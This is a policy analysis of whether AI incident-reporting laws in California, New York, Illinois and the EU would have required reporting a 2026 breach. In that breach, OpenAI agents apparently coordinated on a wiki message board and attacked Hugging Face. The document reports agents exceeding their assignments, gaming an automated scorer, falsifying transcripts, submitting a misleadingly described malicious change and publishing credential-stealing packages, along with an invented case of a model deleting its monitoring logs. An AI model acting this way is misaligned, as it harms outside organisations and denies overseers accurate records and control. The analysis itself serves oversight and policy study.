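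It is also unclear whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI. Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a representative example of the most serious cases, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description. The agents aimed most of their effort at the automatic scorer, and METR believes OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to fool.

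One can reasonably argue that deceiving the scorer counts as deceiving the developer. OpenAI could not have read the work of tens of thousands of agents by hand, so it had to rely on software and the transcripts. A false transcript could mislead anyone who used it later, including the investigators. SB 53 also requires that it be interpreted liberally in line with its purposes. According to the Legislature's findings, one purpose of incident reporting is to help the government respond when models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public.

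The opposing argument is that a scorer grades a test and does not control or monitor a model. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor its evaluation systems by default, unlike its internal coding platform, which it watched closely. If so, there was little live monitoring for the agents to subvert. The statute's wording allows this argument, though it would be odd if a developer could avoid the reporting duty by not monitoring its models.

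The August findings make the evaluation exclusion less likely to apply, because METR found that the tasks were impossible by accident. If OpenAI had deliberately set impossible tasks to see whether agents would cheat and cover their tracks, it could have argued that it designed the test to elicit deception.

The findings on catastrophic risk are mixed. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it went beyond their assignments. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". But most of this evidence is about the attack and the cooperation behind it. The falsified records, the clearest evidence of deception, were few and crude.

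In August, a lawyer could therefore make a serious case that OpenAI had to report the breach, which would have been difficult in July. The case depends on treating the scorer as part of the developer and on finding increased catastrophic risk in some crude experiments with transcripts. The argument that OpenAI did not have to report still seems stronger.

New evidence could change that assessment because the investigation was narrow. It focused on 7 to 13 July and left out both earlier incidents during training and agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents may have deceived OpenAI more directly in those incidents. California has since alleged in a lawsuit that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors", according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

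OpenAI may also have had to mention the breach in its regular summaries to Cal OES of catastrophic risk from internal use. That duty depends on whether the company assessed such a risk, not on whether an incident crossed the reporting threshold. At the August hearing, Cal OES confirmed that it can receive these summaries but did not say whether any mentioned the breach.

### The hearing on 10 August

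Two Assembly committees, on cybersecurity and on privacy and consumer protection, had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when news of the breach appeared. The background paper for members, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not mention deception, the only category under which OpenAI might have had to report the breach.

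John Lindsay of OpenAI told the committees that three unusual conditions had combined to cause the breach: the improvised message channel, a highly persistent model used only internally, and tests with reduced safeguards. He said OpenAI had stopped the tests, redesigned its test environment and brought in outside investigators to review billions of agent actions.

Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, stressed how unusual the summer's AI incidents were, saying that no human had directed the intrusions and that the affected businesses did not know what was happening. He acknowledged that the state had learned of the incidents through voluntary public disclosures. Cal OES's cybersecurity centre had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, which had by then been in force for more than seven months, and was drawing up standard procedures for responding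 to reports of extreme AI incidents.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, he replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not give a number of reports, say which condition was missing or discuss the deception category. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the thresholds gave the state enough information about cyber threats, he said Cal OES was still evaluating them and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

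Bauer-Kahan had already said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Mission Local took her to be discussing how dangerous an incident must be before a company has to report it, but the transcript suggests she mainly doubted whether any company's models were large enough for the law to cover. She said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, then called the narrow definition of an incident a "secondary" problem. Arnold and Llerena call both models in the breach frontier models, so they evidently did not share that doubt about OpenAI.

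Bauer-Kahan also described the law too narrowly. She said a loss of control would count only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The statute requires only one injury. Her error doesn't affect a breach that hurt nobody, but a company that relied on her description might fail to report a loss of control that injured a few people.

She concluded that OpenAI's promised public account of the breach would probably help the state more than a report under SB 53. The four items that SB 53 requires would not have shown Cal OES how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, how hard it was to stop, or whether there were earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena wanted companies to disclose these details, among others.

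### Is the threshold too demanding?

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 requires a developer to establish facts that an incident report is supposed to help uncover. Often nobody can tell without further investigation whether a model deceived its developer or what its behaviour implies about future risk. If a company has to settle these questions before it reports, the state will receive little information about ambiguous incidents, which it most needs to examine.

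The work behind the August report supports this objection. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over nearly three weeks. With about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and still had to qualify their findings on deception. SB 53's deadline is 15 days, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes that a full investigation of such an incident, including whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, could take weeks or months.

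The objection is weaker for OpenAI than for outsiders, because OpenAI had the transcripts from the beginning and the law would have let it file a short report and amend it later. A cautious company could report any plausible case of deception and explain its doubts. But the law does not require this, and a company that thinks a report might be used against it has good reason to wait for proof.

Critics also argue that the threshold lets early warnings go unreported. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If the law had covered loss of control without injury, OpenAI might have had to report one of these episodes before its agents reached Hugging Face. Cal OES has no power under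 SB 53 to stop a test, so a report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, but it would have given the state a chance to ask questions.

In an article published after METR's report, Mission Local quotes a Cal OES spokesperson as saying that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is reasonable, because AI companies face ordinary hacking attempts, as other companies do, and a law about catastrophic risk would be a poor way to collect reports of stolen passwords. Police and other authorities can deal with many breaches. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies about this one.

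Arnold and Llerena want reports of events that reveal dangerous capabilities or serious safety failures, including a loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone, rather than of every cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face breach differed from an ordinary hack in the way Snow had described to legislators. The spokesperson explained why SB 53 has a threshold, but not why that threshold should exclude an autonomous attack on another company.

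Governor Newsom's office gave Mission Local a different defence, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend whether to update them. It does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so it will not automatically consider whether a breach like this one should be reportable.

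### Would the vetoed bill have covered the breach?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and said it could have applied in several ways. He told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong.

The text largely supports his claim. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. It defined this as an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm through any of four kinds of event, two of which closely match what happened. One is a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, and OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test software, not Hugging Face. The other is a critical failure of technical or administrative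 controls, which describes the failure of the isolated environment.

The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents, even those that happened during a test, without anyone having to prove deception or wait for an injury. Other parts of the bill treated testing differently. For example, its ban on uses of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation.

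Wiener's claim is weakest on the requirement that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm mainly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in specified ways such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that a limited breach of a software platform did not demonstrably make such a disaster more likely. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar doubt about whether the breach showed increased catastrophic risk under SB 53. The earlier bill set a somewhat lower bar than SB 53, because the increase did not have to be "material" and the damage threshold was half as large, but a developer would still have had to make a difficult judgement about future risk.

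SB 1047 would have given a developer less room to delay reporting while it made that judgement. It would have required a report within 72 hours of the developer learning of an incident, or learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. SB 53's deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident and does not mention reasonable belief. If the breach had qualified under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had to report it by 24 July at the latest, when it was still telling journalists that its review was under way.

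The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have assessed the company's internal controls and whether it followed its own safety protocol. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or the quality of its response. An auditor might therefore have been able to investigate why OpenAI's earlier warnings did not lead it to prevent the attack, although the first annual audit might not have been finished by July.

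## How do New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US federal government differ?

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident but give developers less time to report one. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm, and its regulator has stronger powers to investigate. However, members of the public there have no formal way to report a developer for breaking the rules for general-purpose models. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents.

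New York's reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives reports | Can the public report? | Required summary | Who may see individual reports |
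|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Yes | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Cal OES, which may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies |
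| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Yes | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | The office, which may share them with other government bodies |
| Illinois (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Yes | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 | Both offices, which may share them with the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies |
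| European Union (enforcement since 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines that include 5 and 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only downstream companies and insiders have formal channels for breaches of the model rules | None under the reporting duty | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
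| US federal government | Nobody | Nothing | None | Nobody | No dedicated channel | None | Not applicable |

### New York: a shorter deadline and wider sharing

Arnold and Llerena point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. So even if the New York and Illinois laws had been in force in July, they would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The answer would still have depended on the deception category, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same conditions for that category in New York.

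New York's deadline is much shorter, and it starts earlier. A developer has 72 hours from the time it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In the earlier hypothetical, where a model deletes monitoring logs, security staff read an alert on 1 March but might not confirm the cause until 10 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 10 March and report it as late as 25 March. In New York, if the alert gave staff enough reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, the company would have to report it by 4 March. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* warns companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

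The reasonable-belief standard partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's objection that developers must establish difficult facts before they report. A New York developer does not have to be certain that its model deceived it. But it must still judge whether the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it can decline to report if it sincerely believes the deception does not.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendments aligned several of the act's definitions with California's. The law created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to receive the reports. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, while Cal OES mainly handles emergencies.

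DIGIT is still very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul announced the hire in September 2026. The office has since opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. They will also pay a share of the office's costs, which California's law does not require, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This funding and expertise could matter as much as the shorter deadline, since a report that arrives in three days is of little use if the office can't assess it.

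The rules for public reports closely follow California's. Anyone can report a critical safety incident by supplying the same four items, and DIGIT does not have to review what the public sends.

New York also differs from California in what officials may do with the information. Large developers in both states must regularly summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. DIGIT may share these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, while SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to share the summaries. DIGIT must also consider sending reports and summaries to the state Attorney General. A New York developer needs DIGIT's agreement to submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas a California developer can specify another reasonable schedule and inform Cal OES.

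DIGIT's first annual summary is due a year after California's, but it must contain more. Besides anonymized and aggregated information about reviewed incidents, it must include:

- any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models
- any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends
- any developments relevant to the law's purposes

New York's summary goes to the Governor, the leaders of both parties in each legislative chamber, and the senior members of both parties on the technology committees. California's SB 53 does not require Cal OES to recommend anything in its summary, so New York links receiving reports more directly to reconsidering the law.

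New York may also be able to change its requirements without new legislation. According to MultiState, the Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could presumably ask developers for more detail, but it is less certain that it could make new kinds of incident reportable, because the statute defines a critical safety incident.

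### Illinois: two recipients and an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the third state law to follow the same basic template. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers do not have to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors until 2028. The first annual summary is due by 1 January 2029, so it could cover up to two years of incidents. Like New York's summary, it must include any changes to the law that the agency recommends.

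Illinois developers must report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General at the same time. They must do so within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Both offices must review the reports.

In Illinois, every report goes immediately to the Attorney General, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In California, a developer reports to an agency that cannot fine it, although the agency may pass the report on. New York has the same maximum penalties as Illinois, but DIGIT only has to consider sharing a report with prosecutors. The Illinois approach increases the conflict between learning from incidents and holding developers accountable. Prosecutors there will not depend on another office to notice a violation,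 but companies' lawyers may write more guarded reports as a result.

Illinois limits access to information about internal use more strictly than New York does. Only staff with a specific need to know may see developers' summaries of internal risk, and the provision on sharing reports with other officials covers only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena criticize such limits because the summaries may contain the earliest evidence of a national security problem, which the federal government is better able to handle. They argue that this information is much less useful if it stays "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". California's law has the same gap.

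In Illinois, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns to the emergency agency as well as the Attorney General, whereas California's protections for such employees do not extend to reports made to Cal OES. The Illinois act also exempts these employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but it refers to reports "made under Section 30", which covers a different subject, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. This looks like a drafting error, and it leaves the exemption less secure than legislators probably intended.

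The independent audit is Illinois's most distinctive requirement. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Because safety frameworks must explain how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, an auditor could discover that staff had failed to investigate alerts.

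However, the audit might not reveal an unreported incident. The auditor has to check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had a sound procedure for identifying incidents without checking whether it had reported them all.

### The European Union's duty to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The act presumes a model is in this group if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states. The article, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue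 delay", and inform national authorities where appropriate. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
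- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's AI Act covers far more ordinary harm than the state laws do. If a model's advice contributed indirectly to one person's death, that could count as a serious incident under the Act. In California, a single death counts only if it results from tampering with a model's weights or a loss of control. But the state laws include a category for deception that requires no injury or damage, and the EU's list has no direct equivalent.

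*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by LawAI, where Arnold and Llerena work, explains why cyberattacks are difficult to classify. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, before they added rules for the general-purpose models those products are built on. "Property" in that definition appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the Hugging Face breach would not have been a serious incident, because it damaged nothing physical.

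The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines extend the definition of serious incidents to include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, and a voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI has signed uses similar wording. The examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The guidelines and the code do not bind courts or companies, but they show how the Commission, the only body that enforces these rules, intends to interpret them.

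The Code of Practice also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, while SB 53 offers developers no similar assurance.

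OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, even though it probably had no duty to report it in California. This does not prove that the EU's rules are better. LawAI notes that the AI Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and that OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. But another model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was the likelier reason OpenAI had to report the incident, and that the report then had to cover the unreleased model too.

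If only unreleased models had taken part, the duty might not have applied. The state laws are clearer on this point because they cover frontier models that developers use only internally. Some scholars argue that the AI Act also covers a model during development if its provider intends to sell it in the EU, but that argument would not extend to a model the company never plans to release.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report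 it. LawAI suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not file a report.

The AI Office has more power than Cal OES to resolve such doubts. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says the office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

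### The separate regime for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for hiring, education and medical care. A frontier developer could have duties under both articles if it also sold such a system. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address reports about general-purpose models.

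Article 73 sets its deadlines in the law. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for widespread infringements and the most severe disruptions. It may file an incomplete report first and add to it later.

These deadlines do not apply yet, because amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, incidents involving these systems will reach the AI Office as serious incident reports only if they also fall under Article 55.

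### How outsiders can alert the AI Office

The EU has more channels for outsiders than California, but each has a restriction that California's public portal does not.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organization complain about a suspected violation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's online complaints tool requires people to identify themselves. The tool covers AI systems under the Office's authority but excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers in Articles 53 to 55. Someone could use it to complain that a chatbot had broken the rules for AI systems, but not that its developer had failed to report a serious incident.

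Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, can file complaints about model providers. A start-up whose product runs on an OpenAI model could file a complaint. The owner of a website that the same model attacked could do so only if they also built an AI system on the model.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should count as having systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. An outside researcher could take evidence to a panel member, but the panel would decide whether to act on it.

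The AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. It accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets the Office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the sender is. Contractors can use it, but California's special protections for safety employees don't cover them.

The moderators of DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, do not fit any of these channels well. They were not OpenAI insiders or, as far as anyone has reported, downstream providers, and the complaints tool does not cover the rules for model providers. They could have written to the AI Office informally or approached the scientific panel. In California, they could have used the public portal. The EU's lack of a public portal is a notable weakness, because outside researchers brought the wiki episode to light.

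### What the Commission has disclosed since August 2026

The Commission does not appear to have published any incident reports, or a summary of those it has received, since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Article 55 does not require a summary, and Article 78 requires officials to protect confidential information they obtain under the act, including trade secrets.

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, since the AI Office may receive reports that no US law requires. But the provision refers to the regulators of other countries, so it is unclear whether a state agency such as Cal OES could make its own agreement.

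Most of what the public knows has come from officials' answers to journalists. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the wiki episode but would not say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) dates the agents' activity from 11 May to 2 July. The Next Web points out that the reporting date determines whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". OpenAI may have met that standard if the report arrived in July, but that would be much harder to argue if it arrived in September, after outside researchers had exposed the episode.

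Even so, these brief answers gave the public details that California's annual summary will not: the company, the incident and, in the RubyGems case, the fact that the company had not filed a report. But journalists had to know what to ask about, and their articles don't show how many other reports the AI Office has received.

The Commission has also described some of its enforcement work. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about models' safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, about copyright and training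 data, went to more than 30 companies.

By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the incidents as the first test of the EU's new powers. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November, the AI Office gave its advisory forum a review of technological developments that included incidents. This review is the nearest thing to a regular account of incidents, but it went to an advisory body and the law did not require it.

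### Proposals for a federal system

The White House's AI Action Plan says the government should promote AI incident response within its existing procedures, but it does not require companies to report anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it fears too much regulation will slow development.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has made a leading proposal for a national database. Under the plan described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report the most serious events, including deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The Center for Data Innovation,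 the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI have also supported a national database.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that a central database would let companies find the root cause of failures that recur at different firms. This is an advantage over separate state systems, in which Cal OES might hear of one failure and DIGIT of another without either office seeing the pattern. But the proposal makes reporting near misses voluntary, and the Hugging Face breach might well have counted as a near miss, since it killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure.

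Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, warned that a sweeping requirement would burden companies and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also thought the proposal was unlikely to pass because reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that took part and acted on what it learned would have evidence that it had behaved responsibly. Her answer is persuasive for companies that fix the problems they report, but if a company reported a failure and did nothing about it, the same record would help anyone suing it.

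### How a federal rule could replace state reports

The California Legislature anticipated that the federal government might create its own reporting system. Under SB 53, a developer can declare that it will follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident reporting rules if Cal OES has adopted a regulation designating that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

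A developer that chooses a federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer. The developer can withdraw its declaration at any time, and Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

The alternative covers only California's incident reporting section, so a large developer using it would still have to publish a safety framework and send Cal OES its summaries of internal risk. However, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end California's reporting system without providing an equivalent.

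New York and Illinois adapted the equivalence clause in different ways. In New York, a developer that follows a federal standard must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. Illinois would let a developer satisfy the whole act, not just its reporting rules, by following a federal standard, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

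California requires neither copies nor audits. If Cal OES designated a federal system and every frontier developer chose to use it, Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from developers. It would still have to produce an annual summary, but unless federal officials shared the developers' reports, it might have only reports from the public to summarize.

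## What can an annual summary reveal about frontier model safety?

SB 53's two annual summaries will be California's first official account of the incidents and employee warnings reported under the law. They can show that a serious incident happened and, if officials include enough detail, how it happened. They are much less useful for judging whether frontier models are becoming safer, because the number of reports also depends on the reporting threshold and how willing people are to report.

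### What the law requires

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The Attorney General must do the same for covered employee reports. Neither report may include information that would compromise a frontier developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that other laws prohibit the offices from disclosing. The Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

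The statute has detailed rules about what to leave out but few about what to include. It does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", or require a breakdown by type of incident or an explanation of causes. Cal OES could probably comply with a single paragraph. Within the confidentiality limits, it could also publish much more, such as how many reports it received and how many it reviewed.

The summaries group incidents by the year Cal OES reviews them, which may be later than the year they occurred. If a developer reports an incident in late December 2026 and Cal OES reviews it in January 2027, the incident may not appear until the summary due in January 2028. A backlog at Cal OES would therefore make incidents appear to fall, then rise once the backlog was cleared.

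The two offices also count different things. Cal OES summarizes incidents, so three reports about one event should count once. The Attorney General summarizes reports, so three employees' reports about one event could count three times.

SB 53 names only the Legislature and the Governor as recipients, but the public will be able to read both summaries. The act requires the offices to submit them under California's *Government Code section 9795*, which requires state agencies to post such reports on their websites. Each report must come with a summary of no more than one page. Legislators receive that page automatically but must ask for the full report, so many may read only the page.

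The phrase "beginning January 1, 2027" leaves some doubt about whether the first report is due that day or later. The entry for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for Cal OES's report and lists no end date for the yearly series. In August 2026, neither the register nor Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed a filing.

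### What the summaries can leave out

The reporting threshold will exclude more events than any other factor. Cal OES told legislators that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, so the best-known AI incident of 2026 may be missing from the first summary.

The summary will also omit public reports that Cal OES chooses not to review. Even a reviewed report may be left out, because the summary covers "critical safety incidents". If a cautious developer reports a borderline case of deception and Cal OES decides that it does not qualify, the agency could reasonably exclude it. Legislators would then not learn about the cases that best show where the definition is unclear. Cal OES could avoid this by also publishing the number of reports it judged not to qualify and the most common reasons.

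The annual summary also does not have to mention anything from developers' quarterly summaries of internal risk.

The Attorney General's summary will not cover a safety engineer who complains only to a manager or a federal authority, or a product engineer who relies on the general whistleblower law. If it lists no reports, employees may have had no concerns, trusted their company's internal channel, or been afraid to come forward.

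Comparing the two summaries could still be useful. Suppose Cal OES lists no incidents for a year in which the Attorney General's summary includes two employees' claims that their companies failed to report one. Readers could not tell whether the employees were right, but they would have a reason to doubt that the Cal OES count was complete.

### Anonymity among a handful of developers

Few companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity. The three invented entries below describe the earlier hypothetical case of a coding model that deletes its monitoring logs.

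- **High detail (invented):** In March 2026, a developer discovered that a frontier model it used internally to write code had deleted entries from its monitoring logs. An automated alert went unread for nine days because the same tool had produced hundreds of false alarms. The developer has since moved the logs to a system that the model cannot alter.
- **Medium detail (invented):** In 2026, a frontier model in internal use interfered with its developer's monitoring. The developer's staff discovered the problem. Nobody suffered an injury.
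- **Low detail (invented):** Cal OES reviewed one critical safety incident in 2026. It involved deception of a developer.

The high-detail entry would let other developers check whether their own models can alter logs and whether their staff ignore alerts. But a journalist who knew which companies were using such a model in March might be able to narrow the candidates to one or two. The medium-detail entry is safer for the company but leaves out the cause. Other developers would learn nothing they could use from the low-detail entry.

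The month helps to identify the company but teaches other developers little, so Cal OES could remove it and keep the unread alert and the solution. Removing the month would not hide the company if the incident were already famous. If an entry described hundreds of agents using a shared message board to plan an attack on another company, readers would recognize OpenAI without a date.

Combining incidents into totals does little to conceal their details when there are only one or two. A total based on one incident describes that incident. If two developers each report one, either can subtract its own case and learn about the other's. A total of zero would mean that Cal OES had not reviewed a critical safety incident at any frontier developer.

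OpenAI can anonymize its own disclosures more easily than Cal OES can, because it is hiding each affected organization among more than 100, while Cal OES has to hide a developer among a handful. OpenAI's page on incidents affecting other organizations groups the incidents into categories, such as bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials and "agent spam" (unwanted posts on other people's websites), according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Several of the organizations had asked for confidentiality, Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports. SB 53 does not specify whether Cal OES must conceal the victim's identity as well as the developer's.

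The Attorney General faces an even harder problem, because the employer is the reader most likely to identify an employee. If eight people at a company are responsible for a certain risk, one sentence about a dispute over ignored alerts might be enough to identify the employee. The Attorney General's summary will therefore probably be vaguer than Cal OES's.

### What a count of zero means

A simple model shows how little a zero reveals when the reporting rate is unknown. Suppose that reportable incidents happen independently, at an average rate of λ per year, and that each has a probability p of being in an official report. The number of reports in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often independent events occur, with an average of λp. The chance of receiving no reports is:

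e^(−λp)

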